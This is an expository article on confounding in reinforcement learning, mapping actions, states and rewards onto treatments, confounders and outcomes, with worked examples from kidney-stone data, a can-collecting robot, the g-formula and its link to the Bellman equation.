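# Confounding in reinforcement learning: actions as treatments, environment states as confounders

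## Background: the agent's decision loop and the language of cause and effect

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Causal inference is the study of how a treatment affects an outcome, often using records of cases where nobody controlled who got the treatment. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) points out that the two fields developed with almost no contact. They share a problem, though, because an agent choosing an action and a doctor choosing between two drugs both need to predict what their choice will cause. Confounding is a common reason such predictions go wrong. It occurs when another factor influences both the action and its apparent result, so that the two vary together even if the action does nothing.

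### A robot that collects cans

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's (2018) reinforcement learning textbook, describes a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. A learning program, the agent, makes the robot's high-level decisions. At each step it reads the battery level, high or low, and picks an action: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (if the battery is low) return to base and recharge. The environment is everything the agent cannot change at will, including the robot's own motors and battery. The state is the condition of the environment when the agent chooses, which in this example is the battery level. After each action, the agent receives a new state and a number called the reward. The reward is 1 for each can collected and −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot.

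The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of rewards from a given step onwards. Usually later rewards count for less, by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that collects two cans, then recharges, then collects three has a return of 2 + 0 + 0.81 × 3 = 4.43.

A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action from what it observes. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy. The action value is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following a given policy afterwards. An action with a lower immediate reward can have a higher action value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search collects two cans on average. From a high charge it leaves the battery high nine times in ten, and from a low charge it ends one time in five in a rescue, with no cans and a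 reward of −3. Searching on a low battery then has an expected immediate reward of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1, while recharging earns nothing. But if the robot follows the policy above from then on, the action value is about 16.5 for recharging and 16.2 for searching, because of the state that recharging leads to.

Sutton and Barto's theory assumes that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. A task with this property is a Markov decision process. Agents often see less than the full state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard extension, in which the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state, such as a noisy sensor reading.

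Reinforcement learning methods also differ in how they get data. In online learning, the agent acts, observes what follows, and updates its policy from the results. It may also learn from stored experience collected under its own earlier policies, as long as it keeps acting. In offline learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of actions, usually someone else's, and does not interact with the environment until training is over. The policy that produced the record, whether human or machine, is called the behaviour policy. Offline learning is attractive where new trials are expensive or put people at risk, as in medicine or driving.

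If a caretaker steers the can robot by remote control for a month and engineers then train an agent on the log, the caretaker's habits are the behaviour policy. If the caretaker always recharged on a low battery, the log contains no data about searching on a low battery, so no algorithm can learn from it what such a search would do. Sutton and Barto therefore require what they call coverage, which means that the behaviour policy takes, at least occasionally, every action that the new policy would take in the same state. The corresponding condition in causal inference is overlap, which means that every action under comparison has some chance of occurring in every relevant state.

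### Kidney stones: treatment, outcome, confounder

In causal inference, the treatment is the variable whose effect is being studied, and the outcome is the variable used to measure that effect. A confounder is a common cause of both. A hidden confounder is one that is missing from the learner's data.

The textbook example comes from medicine. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, compared ways of removing kidney stones. Of their 1,052 patients, 350 had open surgery (treatment A below) and 350 had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a form of keyhole surgery (treatment B). They counted a treatment as a success if after three months the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm. By that measure B did better, with 83% against 78%. Léon Bottou, in the web essay *Confounding*, sets out the same patients by the size of their stones:

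| | A: open surgery | B: keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (81 with small stones and 192 with large stones), and treatment B succeeded in 289 of 350 (234 and 55). A has the lower success rate overall, even though it has the higher rate for both small and large stones. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

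This happened because doctors tried to avoid open surgery, which can cause complications, unless the stones were very large. As a result, 75% of the patients in column A had large stones, compared with 23% in column B. Large stones are also harder to treat by either method. Stone size therefore influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which makes it a confounder.

The arithmetic makes the fault visible. Write a for the treatment, y for success and z for stone size. The overall success rate of a treatment is an average over sizes:

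P(y | a) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z | a)

The weights P(z | a) are the shares of small and large stones among the patients who got treatment a. They are 0.249 and 0.751 for A, and 0.771 and 0.229 for B. The overall comparison is therefore between mostly difficult cases treated with A and mostly easy cases treated with B.

Adjustment keeps the success rates within each size and gives both treatments the same weights, namely the shares among all patients. Let do(a) stand for giving everyone treatment a, whatever the doctors would have chosen. The adjustment formula is:

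P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z)

Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones and 343 had large ones, so the weights are 0.51 and 0.49.

- Treatment A: 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 = 0.833
- Treatment B: 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 = 0.779

A now leads by 5.4 percentage points, whereas it trailed by 4.6 points in the raw totals. With groups of this size, the standard error of the corrected difference is about 3.4 points, so this is evidence that open surgery (A) is better, but not proof. The example does show that a raw comparison can rank two treatments in the wrong order.

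The correction also depends on two conditions. The first is overlap, which holds here because each treatment has at least 80 patients in each size group. The second is that stone size is the only confounder, and Bottou doubts that anyone could be certain of this. An experienced surgeon may have been available only on some days, which could have affected both the choice of operation and its success. We cannot tell from the records whether a table that took this into account would reverse the conclusion a second time.

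An experiment can prevent confounding by choosing the operation at random, for example by throwing dice. Then neither the surgeon's availability nor anything else about the case influences the choice. But doctors must give up choosing the operation they think is best for each patient.

### Graphs, equations and the do-operator

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The kidney-stone graph has three arrows: from stone size to treatment, from stone size to recovery, and from treatment to recovery. *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (Lu, Schölkopf and Hernández-Lobato, 2018) uses this example to explain that, under confounding, the association between treatment and recovery mixes the effect of treatment, which runs along the arrow from treatment to recovery, with a spurious association, which runs through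 the fork treatment ← stone size → recovery.

A back-door path is one that begins with an arrow pointing into the treatment, as this fork does. The survey *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* gives the usual rule for choosing which variables to adjust for, the back-door criterion: the variables must block every back-door path, and none of them may be an effect of the treatment. If the data include all the direct causes of the treatment, adjusting for them is enough, a result that *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

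A table of counts doesn't show which variables are effects of the treatment and so must not be adjusted for. That depends on the direction of the arrows in the causal graph. Suppose the rows above had sorted patients by heavy or light bleeding during the operation, with exactly the same numbers. Bleeding is partly a result of the operation. If nothing else confounded the comparison, the totals of 78% and 83% would be the correct ones, and splitting the table would hide part of what the treatments do.

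A structural causal model puts equations behind the arrows. Bareinboim and colleagues define it by four parts: variables inside the model, background variables whose values come from outside it, a function for each inside variable that computes its value from its direct causes and some of the background variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Their simplest example is a clinic with two treatments, 0 and 1. The background variable U is the patient's age on a scale from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The physician's choice X and the patient's recovery Y follow two equations:

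X = 1 if U < 0.8, otherwise 0

Y = 1 if U < 0.4 − ΔX, otherwise 0

Here Δ, a number between 0 and 0.4, is how much worse treatment 1 is than treatment 0. Suppose Δ = 0.1. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovered, because the physician gave it only to the oldest fifth of patients, who do not recover on either treatment. The recovery rate on treatment 1 is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, so treatment 1 looks far better even though it is worse by construction.

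The do-operator defines "worse" precisely. The intervention do(X = 0) replaces the first equation with X = 0 and leaves the second unchanged. In the graph, this removes every arrow into X. The recovery rate is 40% under do(X = 0) and 30% under do(X = 1). In reinforcement learning, the first equation is the behaviour policy, and an intervention can replace it with another policy as well as with a constant.

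Leaving the second equation unchanged is a substantive assumption. For the kidney stones, Bottou states the assumption that a procedure's success depends on the patient's condition and the procedure, and that this dependence stays the same if doctors change how they choose procedures.

P(y | a) is the frequency of y among the cases in which a happened, and P(y | do(a)) is the frequency y would have if something outside the system set a in every case. Lu and colleagues describe confounding as the discrepancy between the two. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) illustrates it with visits to the doctor. Illness is common among people who visit a doctor, so P(illness | visit) is high. Sending a random person to the doctor does not make that person ill, so P(illness | do(visit)) is the ordinary rate of illness.

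In the clinic, adjusting for age would not help even an analyst who knew every patient's age. The physician never gives both treatments at the same age, so overlap fails and the analyst cannot compare the treatments at any age. Learning what treatment 0 does for younger patients requires either giving it to them or already knowing the second equation.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues link to seeing, doing and imagining. Schulte and Poupart's example of an agent is a hockey or soccer player, whose questions show how the levels differ.

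"How often does a shot lead to a goal?" is a question about seeing. The answer is P(y | a), which anyone with enough match records can estimate.

The question "If I take a shot, will I score?" concerns P(y | do(a)), the probability of outcome y when the action is set to a. Estimating this probability from match records may be misleading, because a player's health can affect both the decision to shoot and the quality of the shot.

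Answering the question "I passed and we failed to score. What if I had taken a shot?" requires imagining a different action in the same moment. The answer is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Experiments cannot settle such a question directly because nobody can replay the moment with the other action. Answering it takes a model of how the outcome came about, such as a structural causal model.

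In the kidney stone example, the treatment, the outcome and the confounder are easy to identify. The can robot's action resembles a treatment and its reward an outcome, and the battery level influences both, as a confounder would. But the battery level also results from the robot's earlier actions, and an agent that learns online has access to the observations behind its own choices, while someone reading a hospital's files lacks access to those behind the doctors' choices. So which parts of an agent's world play each causal role, and when does it matter?

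## How an action, a state and a reward take the roles of treatment, confounder and outcome

The causal roles are easiest to identify in a contextual bandit, where the agent observes a state, takes one action and receives one reward, and the action has no effect on the next state. The kidney-stone records have this form. The state is the size of the stone, the action is the operation, the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the behaviour policy is how the doctors chose between operations. *How Balanced Should Causal Covariates Be?* (2025) describes an observational study that compares a treatment with a control as a special case of off-policy evaluation, which uses data from one policy to estimate how well another would do.

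### The state as a common cause

When the caretaker steers the can-collecting robot, the battery level is a confounder because it affects both the action and the reward. The arrow from state to action comes from the policy, because the caretaker checks the battery before choosing. The arrow from state to reward comes from the environment, because a search on a low battery may end in a rescue. If the caretaker chose by tossing a coin, the battery level would no longer affect the action, so there would be no confounding.

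Schulte and Poupart describe a numerical model of a soccer player. The player is healthy half the time, the player is close to the goal half the time, and the goalie is healthy half the time, all independently. The player shoots only when healthy and close, and a shot scores only if the player is healthy and close and the goalie is unhealthy. Half of the player's shots therefore score. If a coach ordered a shot at a random moment, it would score only one time in eight, because all three conditions would have to hold by chance. The rates differ because two of the three conditions already hold whenever the player decides to shoot.

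The player's health and position are confounders here, since both influence shooting and scoring. The goalie's health influences only scoring, so leaving it out does not bias the comparison, although including it would make the predictions more accurate. If the player tossed a coin to settle some decisions, the toss would influence only the action, so it would not be a confounder either. Adjusting for the toss would make the comparison impossible, because the player always takes the same action when the state and the toss are the same.

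Only a variable can be a confounder, so the environment as a whole is usually not one. Bareinboim and colleagues model the environment as a collection of autonomous mechanisms, each of which determines some variable from its causes. "A shot by a healthy player near the goal beats an unhealthy goalie" is one such mechanism. It stays the same from one shot to the next, so it cannot vary with the player's choices. Even among the variables in an environment, most are not confounders for a given decision. The environment itself can be a confounder when a log pools data from several environments. For example, if one office has more cans than another and a caretaker who searches more often, the office is a variable that confounds the effect of searching.

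### Observing the causes of the action

Adjusting for every variable in a log can create bias. Statisticians traditionally defined a confounder as a variable associated with both treatment and outcome. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) explains that this definition fails because adjusting for some such variables creates bias. Suppose the caretaker searches less when in a hurry, a party in the building makes cans plentiful, and hurry and parties are unrelated. The log marks a day as "unusual" if the caretaker is in a hurry, there is a party, or both. An unusual day without a hurried caretaker must be a party day, so among unusual days, more searching goes with more cans, even if searching is no better than waiting.

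Adjusting for all the direct causes of the action is enough, and a lemma by Schulte and Poupart shows why. Let x stand for the values of a set of variables that includes every direct cause of the action. Then:

P(y | x, do(a)) = P(y | x, a)

Among cases where everything that influenced the choice of action was the same, the outcomes observed after action a have the same distribution as they would if someone had imposed a.

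The proof uses the probability that a causal graph assigns to a complete case, which is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. Imposing action a removes only one factor from this product, the probability that the policy would have chosen a. That factor depends only on the action's direct causes, so it is the same in all cases with the same x and a. The share of these cases with outcome y is the total probability of those with y divided by the total probability of them all. The factor multiplies both totals and cancels out, so removing it doesn't change the share.

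In the kidney stone data, doctors chose open surgery for 87 of the 357 patients with small stones, or 24.4%. If they considered only stone size, open surgery for all 357 would have produced about 332 successes and 25 failures. The 87 operations produced 24.4% of each, or 81 successes and 6 failures. The 24.4% cancels when we calculate the success rate, which stays at 93%. The percentage must be above zero, because a group without any open surgery has no success rate to calculate.

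The direct cause of an action is whatever the policy responds to, which may be a reading rather than the quantity it measures. If the caretaker sees only an unreliable battery gauge, adjusting for the gauge reading is enough to remove confounding, even though the gauge has no effect on the number of cans. VanderWeele and Shpitser define a confounder as a pre-treatment variable that belongs to some set that removes all confounding and would fail to do so without any one of its members. The gauge reading and the battery's charge both meet this definition, but only the charge is a confounder under the common-cause definition.

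The lemma amounts to a practical test of whether a learner could carry out the behaviour policy using only its own observations. *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025) makes this test its central condition. If the learner could do so, its observations include the causes of the recorded actions. A fully observed state also prevents confounding in a second way, because it contains everything that affects the reward apart from the action and chance. Even if the policy responded to something outside the state, such as the day of the week, that could not bias a comparison of actions within the state.

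### The correspondence, item by item

The table matches the terms for a single decision, with examples from the kidney-stone records.

| Reinforcement learning | Causal inference | Kidney stones |
|---|---|---|
| State | Covariates, which are confounders if they influence both action and reward | Stone size |
| Action | Treatment | Open or keyhole surgery |
| Reward | Outcome | Success or failure |
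| Behaviour policy | Treatment-assignment rule | The doctors' way of choosing |
| Action probability under the behaviour policy | Propensity score | 24.4% for open surgery on small stones |
| Policy under evaluation | Treatment regime | "Open surgery for everyone" |
| Action value | Mean potential outcome within a state | 93.1% for open surgery on small stones |
| Advantage | Conditional treatment effect, measured against the policy's usual choices | +4.9 points for open surgery on small stones |
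| Importance weighting | Inverse propensity weighting | Weight of 4.1 for open surgery on small stones |
| Coverage | Overlap | Both operations occur for both sizes |

A potential outcome, written Y_a, is the outcome a case would have if its treatment were a. Each patient has one potential outcome for open surgery and one for keyhole surgery, but the records contain only the one for the operation the patient had. VanderWeele and Shpitser define the absence of confounding given a set of variables S to mean that, among cases with the same S, the potential outcomes are independent of the treatment received.

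Textbooks usually treat the action value as the average reward observed after action a in state s, but *Estimating and Improving Dynamic Treatment Regimes With a Time-Varying Instrumental Variable* (2021) defines it as an average over potential outcomes, which in the single-decision case is E[Y_a | s]. By the lemma, the two averages are equal if the state includes the direct causes of the action. Otherwise they can differ, and an algorithm that estimates the observed average may choose the wrong action.

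Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that when there is more than one decision, the reward is the outcome of one period and the return is the cumulative outcome, so no single term corresponds to a statistician's outcome variable.

### The advantage as a treatment effect

The advantage of an action is its action value minus the average value of the state under the policy:

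A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q(s, a)

Here Q is the action value and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. In *Direct Advantage Estimation*, Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021) interpret the advantage as the causal effect of the action. A medical trial usually compares a treatment with one specific alternative, but an agent often has many actions, and it is unclear which should be the benchmark. Pan and colleagues therefore compare each action with the policy's usual mix of actions.

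The measured benefit of an action depends on what it is compared with. Compared with keyhole surgery, open surgery raises the success rate by about 6 percentage points for small stones and about 4 for large ones. Its advantage under the doctors' policy is about 5 points for small stones and 1 point for large ones. The doctors already chose open surgery for 77% of large stones, so the policy's average success rate for those stones already includes most of the benefit. With two actions, the advantage of one equals its effect relative to the other, multiplied by the probability that the policy takes the other. An action that the policy always takes therefore has an advantage of zero, however effective it is. The difference between two actions' advantages in the same state is the ordinary treatment effect.

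Pan and colleagues prefer the advantage partly because it depends less on what the agent does later. In their example, an agent moves along a chain of states and picks "up" for a reward of 1 or "down" for 0, and neither choice affects which state comes next. The action value of "up" includes all later rewards, so it changes whenever the later policy changes, while the advantage depends only on the policy in the current state. They also tracked both quantities while an agent learned a simplified version of the video game Breakout, and the advantage changed less from one policy update to the next.

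They could define a causal effect without the do-operator because they assumed full observability, which rules out hidden confounders. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to partial observability by replacing the state with the agent's history of observations, actions and rewards. They also separate the effect of the action from luck. If open surgery removes a patient's small stones, for example, the reward of 1 splits into 0.88 expected from the doctors' usual choices, 0.05 for choosing open surgery and 0.07 for luck. On 47 Atari games, their agent performed about as well as Rainbow DQN, an established game-playing agent, with a tenth of the data. This is good evidence that the advantage can be learned efficiently, but it doesn't test the method against hidden confounding, since the agent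 collected its own data.

### Importance weighting as propensity weighting

Suppose a log comes from behaviour policy μ and we want the expected reward of another policy π. Multiplying and dividing by μ(a | s) gives:

Σ_s P(s) Σ_a π(a | s) Q(s, a) = Σ_s P(s) Σ_a μ(a | s) × [π(a | s) / μ(a | s)] × Q(s, a)

The right-hand side averages the rewards in the log, each multiplied by the ratio π(a | s) / μ(a | s). Reinforcement learning researchers call this importance weighting. If π always takes action a, the weight is 1/μ(a | s) for cases with that action and 0 for all others. This is inverse propensity weighting, which *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) traces to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

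For the policy "open surgery for everyone", the weights are 357/87 = 4.10 for small stones and 343/263 = 1.30 for large ones, because the doctors chose open surgery for 87 of the 357 small stones and 263 of the 343 large ones.

- Small stones: 81 successes × 357/87 = 332.4
- Large stones: 192 successes × 343/263 = 250.4

The total is 582.8 successes among 700 patients, or 83.3%. Adjustment gave the same figure, as it must when the propensities come from the same table. Weighting makes each treated patient represent similar patients who had the other operation.

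The same method can evaluate a policy that depends on the state. For "keyhole surgery for small stones, open surgery for large ones", it gives a success rate of (234 × 357/270 + 192 × 343/263) / 700 = 80.0%, compared with 80.3% for the doctors' actual choices. If stone size is the only confounder, this rule would have done about as well as the doctors did, though the measure leaves out complications.

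Weighting becomes unreliable when some propensities are small. If the doctors had used open surgery for only 1% of small stones, three or four patients would have represented all 357, and one more or one fewer failure would have shifted the estimate considerably. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* gives the general result that, with a known behaviour policy, the estimate is unbiased but its variance can grow as the two policies overlap less. It also describes doubly robust methods, which combine weights with a model of the outcome and give accurate estimates if either one is accurate.

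A machine can record the probability with which it chose each action, but nobody has such a record for the doctors. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests estimating the behaviour policy from the data in such cases, and the 24.4% is an estimate of this kind. But Rawat warns that even exact action probabilities do not rule out confounding. We could know exactly how often doctors chose open surgery for each stone size and still not know whether they also considered which surgeon was available.

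### Conditions that come with the mapping

Rawat points out that calling an action a treatment, a state a confounder and a reward an outcome does not guarantee that the assumptions behind those terms hold. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026), for instance, assumes consistency, positivity (also called overlap) and no hidden confounding. The potential-outcome notation adds the assumption of no interference.

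Consistency means that if a case received treatment a, its observed outcome is Y_a. For an agent, this requires the action's name in the log to mean what the agent will do. If the caretaker searched under every desk and the agent's "search" is a quick tour of the corridor, the log gives the value of a different action. In their Atari experiments, Pan and Schölkopf use "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The treatment is then the command, not the movement on the screen, and its effect depends on the previous action, which the learner must include in the state or history.

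Overlap depends on which policy is being evaluated and what counts as the state. It fails in every state under the soccer player's deterministic policy, just as it failed at every age in the clinic where age alone decided the treatment. Even the one-in-eight figure for shots at random moments had to be calculated from the model, because the log has no shots by a player who is unhealthy or far from the goal. Overlap also fails for the policy "shoot whenever close to the goal", which includes shots by an unhealthy player. The log has none of these, so their weight would be 1/0.

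Leaving health out of the state makes it a hidden confounder, because it still influences both shooting and scoring. Both actions now occur in the same recorded state, but only because a player close to the goal appears to shoot half of the time when health is ignored. The player can solve the problem by doing the opposite of the usual rule at random, say one time in ten, so that every action has a probability of at least 0.1 in every state. Rawat cautions that such exploration improves coverage but does not remove confounding. If the other nine choices in ten depend on something missing from the log, the comparison is still biased.

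No interference means the outcome of one case does not depend on the treatments of others. Two robots collecting cans in the same office violate this condition, because a can collected by one is no longer available to the other. A ridesharing company's decision to pay drivers more in one district also violates it if the higher pay draws drivers away from a neighbouring district. *Causal Deepsets for Off-policy Evaluation under Spatial or Spatio-temporal Interferences* (2024) addresses this kind of problem by computing weights from the states and actions of a whole neighbourhood. Within a single episode, decisions affect one another by design, since each action helps determine the states in which the agent chooses later actions.

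## Several decisions in a row: when a state is both a confounder and a result of earlier actions

The can robot's battery level confounds the effect of searching, but it also depends partly on the caretaker's earlier choices, since every search drains the battery. Epidemiologists call this treatment-confounder feedback, in which an earlier action changes a state that then influences both the next action and the outcome. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) describes an example from hospital care, where an infusion of fluid improves a patient's blood pressure, which then affects whether doctors give a drug to raise it. The review *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* describes a similar loop in HIV care before 2016. Doctors started antiretroviral drugs only when a patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, fell below a threshold, and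 the drugs then raised the count.

Feedback complicates the adjustment that worked on the kidney stones, as the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains. An analyst should compare patients within each value of the later state, because that state confounds the later action. But the state is also an effect of the earlier action, and adjusting for an effect of a treatment causes bias.

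### Robins and the smelter workers

The physician James Robins worked out a solution in the 1980s. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) traces his interest in causation to workers' compensation cases, in which he had to testify whether chemicals at work had probably caused a death or an illness. His 1986 paper, *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, concerns a difficulty with such evidence. Workers in poor health tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure. Employment therefore influences later exposure and also predicts death. If exposure makes people ill enough to leave, employment is also a result of earlier exposure.

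Robins showed that standard methods may then underestimate the harm whether or not they adjust for employment. He reanalysed the records of copper smelter workers who had breathed arsenic and found that arsenic raised deaths from lung cancer and from all causes combined, two effects that standard methods had missed. The work spread slowly. Richardson and Rotnitzky call the paper a difficult read, and no major statistical journal published Robins's work on treatments that vary over time until 1992.

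### A two-step example

Suppose doctors follow 2,000 patients through two steps (the numbers here are invented). At step 1 a coin toss decides who gets a treatment, so nothing confounds that choice. At step 2, 40% of the patients who got the treatment are ill, compared with 80% of those who did not. The doctors then treat 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the well ones. Treatment at step 2 raises the chance of eventual success from 0.3 to 0.5 for an ill patient, and from 0.8 to 0.9 for a well one.

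| Step 1 | State at step 2 | Successes if treated at step 2 | Successes if untreated at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | Ill (400 patients) | 180 of 360 (50%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Treated | Well (600) | 54 of 60 (90%) | 432 of 540 (80%) |
| Untreated | Ill (800) | 360 of 720 (50%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Untreated | Well (200) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 144 of 180 (80%) |

Of the 420 patients treated both times, 234 (56%) succeeded, compared with 168 (65%) of the 260 who were never treated, so never treating looks better in the raw data.

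The truth is the other way round. If everyone got the treatment both times, 40% would be ill at step 2 and half of these would succeed, while 90% of the others would:

- Always treat: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74
- Never treat: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40

The raw comparison fails because the doctors mostly treat ill patients. Among the patients who got both treatments, 86% were ill at step 2, although treatment at step 1 leaves only 40% of patients ill. Among those who got neither, 31% were ill at step 2, although going without treatment at step 1 leaves 80% ill.

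Ordinary adjustment does better because it ranks the two policies correctly, but it underestimates the difference between them. It weights the results for ill and well patients by their shares of all 2,000 patients at step 2, which are 60% and 40%. Always treating then scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66, and never treating scores 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.50. The difference is 16 points, but it should be 34, because the adjustment leaves out the benefit of treatment at step 1. Among ill patients treated at step 2, half succeeded whether or not they had also been treated at step 1. The early treatment helps only by making fewer people ill, so a comparison among people who are all ill, or all well, misses this benefit.

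Adjustment can also make a treatment appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose that neither treatment in the example affects success. Instead, half of the patients have a strong constitution, which nobody records, and 90% of them succeed, compared with 30% of the weak patients. Without treatment at step 1, 60% of the strong patients and all of the weak ones are ill at step 2. With treatment, 20% of the strong and 60% of the weak are ill. Overall, 80% of untreated patients and 40% of treated patients are ill at step 2, as before.

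Among the ill, the success rate is now 45% for patients who were treated at step 1 and 52.5% for those who were not. Among the well, the rates are 70% and 90%. The treatment looks harmful in both groups even though it has no effect on success. This happens because people who are ill despite treatment tend to be weak, while people who are well without it are all strong. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, a reanalysis of the diabetes trial ACCORD, faced this problem. A patient's average blood sugar during the trial depended on earlier treatment and on unmeasured risk factors, so ordinary adjustment for it would have biased the estimated effect of the earlier treatment.

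### The g-formula

Robins's solution was to weight each state by how common it would be after the actions in question. With l for the state at step 2, the g-formula for two fixed actions is:

P(y | do(a₁, a₂)) = Σ_l P(y | a₁, l, a₂) P(l | a₁)

The adjustment formula weights each state by P(l), its share among all patients. The g-formula weights each state by P(l | a₁), its share among patients who got action a₁ at step 1. In the first version of the example, every number in the calculation comes from the table. The weights are 0.4 and 0.6 after treatment and 0.8 and 0.2 without it, which gives the correct values of 0.74 and 0.40.

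The formula follows from writing out the probability of a complete case:

P(a₁) × P(l | a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁, l) × P(y | a₁, l, a₂)

Setting both actions by intervention removes P(a₁) and P(a₂ | a₁, l), which describe how the coin flip determined the first action and how the doctors chose the second. Summing what remains over l gives the g-formula.

It also gives the right answer when constitution matters and treatment does not. The result is 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.60 with treatment at step 1, and 0.8 × 0.525 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.60 without it. The calculation doesn't require knowing any patient's constitution, because the doctors responded only to illness.

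The success rates and the shares of ill patients both change with the first treatment, though, and that answer is correct only because the changes cancel exactly. Richardson and Rotnitzky explain that simple statistical models, such as logistic regression, generally cannot reproduce this cancellation. Given enough patients, an analyst who uses such models will report an effect where there is none. This problem, which they call the null paradox, led Robins to develop other methods.

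An alternative is to weight the data. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) uses inverse probability weights to adjust for confounders that earlier treatment affects. Of the 1,000 patients treated at step 1, the doctors treated 90% of the ill and 10% of the well at step 2. Dividing each group's successes by the share treated gives 180/0.9 + 54/0.1 = 740 successes per 1,000, which is again 0.74. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) gives the reinforcement learning version, which weights each episode by the product of the importance weights at each step. This product can become very large. For example, five successive actions that the behaviour policy takes one time in ten have a combined weight of 100,000.

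Raw comparisons can also exaggerate a benefit. Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, reuse a teaching example by Naimi and colleagues with a million hypothetical HIV patients and two visits. At the second visit, 69% of patients with a high viral load get treatment, compared with 31% of the others. In the raw data, the outcome, CD4 count, averages 61 cells per cubic millimetre higher in patients who always got treatment than in those who never did. Within each level of viral load, the difference is about 43. The g-formula gives a difference of 50, from an average of 150 with treatment at both visits and 100 with none.

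The "g" refers to generalized treatment regimes, which include rules that respond to the patient's condition. Medical statisticians call such rules dynamic treatment regimes. To evaluate one, an analyst replaces a₂ with the action the rule prescribes in state l. For example, the rule "treat everyone at step 1, then only the ill" gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68.

### Computed backwards, the g-formula is the Bellman recursion

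Reinforcement learning has its own standard way to evaluate a policy, the Bellman equation. It sets the value of an action equal to the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. In *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) it has this form, apart from the labels of the steps:

Q_t(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V_{t+1}(s′) | s, a], where V_t(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q_t(s, a)

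Here s′ is the next state. To see the match, write the g-formula for a policy π that may choose at random, with Y for the outcome:

Σ_{a₁} π(a₁) Σ_l P(l | a₁) Σ_{a₂} π(a₂ | a₁, l) E[Y | a₁, l, a₂]

Each factor depends only on what stands to its left, so we can calculate the expression from the inside out:

1. Q₂(a₁, l, a₂) = E[Y | a₁, l, a₂]
2. V₂(a₁, l) = Σ_{a₂} π(a₂ | a₁, l) Q₂(a₁, l, a₂)
3. Q₁(a₁) = Σ_l P(l | a₁) V₂(a₁, l)
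4. V₁ = Σ_{a₁} π(a₁) Q₁(a₁)

The two lines for Q are the Bellman equation for a task whose only reward comes at the end. The two lines for V average over the policy's choices, as in the Bellman equation.

In the first version of the example, a policy could decide whether to treat by tossing a fair coin at each step. The values of Q₂ are the success rates in the table. Averaging the treated and untreated rates gives V₂ = 0.40 for ill patients and 0.85 for well ones. Then Q₁ is 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.67 for treating at step 1 and 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.49 for not treating. The policy's value is the average of these two Q₁ values, 0.58.

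Dawid and Didelez show in *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment strategies* (2010) that the match holds for any number of steps. The calculation starts from complete histories and averages alternately over the next state and the next action until no history is left. They recognise this as backward induction, the basic algorithm of dynamic programming. *IGC-Net for conditional average potential outcome estimation over time* (2024) adds intermediate rewards. Its update takes the expectation of the current reward plus γ times the next value, which is the discounted Bellman equation.

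According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, Robins reinvented dynamic programming in 1989 without knowing of Richard Bellman's work from the 1950s. He thought the method would be of only theoretical interest for finding the best treatment rules from epidemiological data, because the estimation was so difficult.

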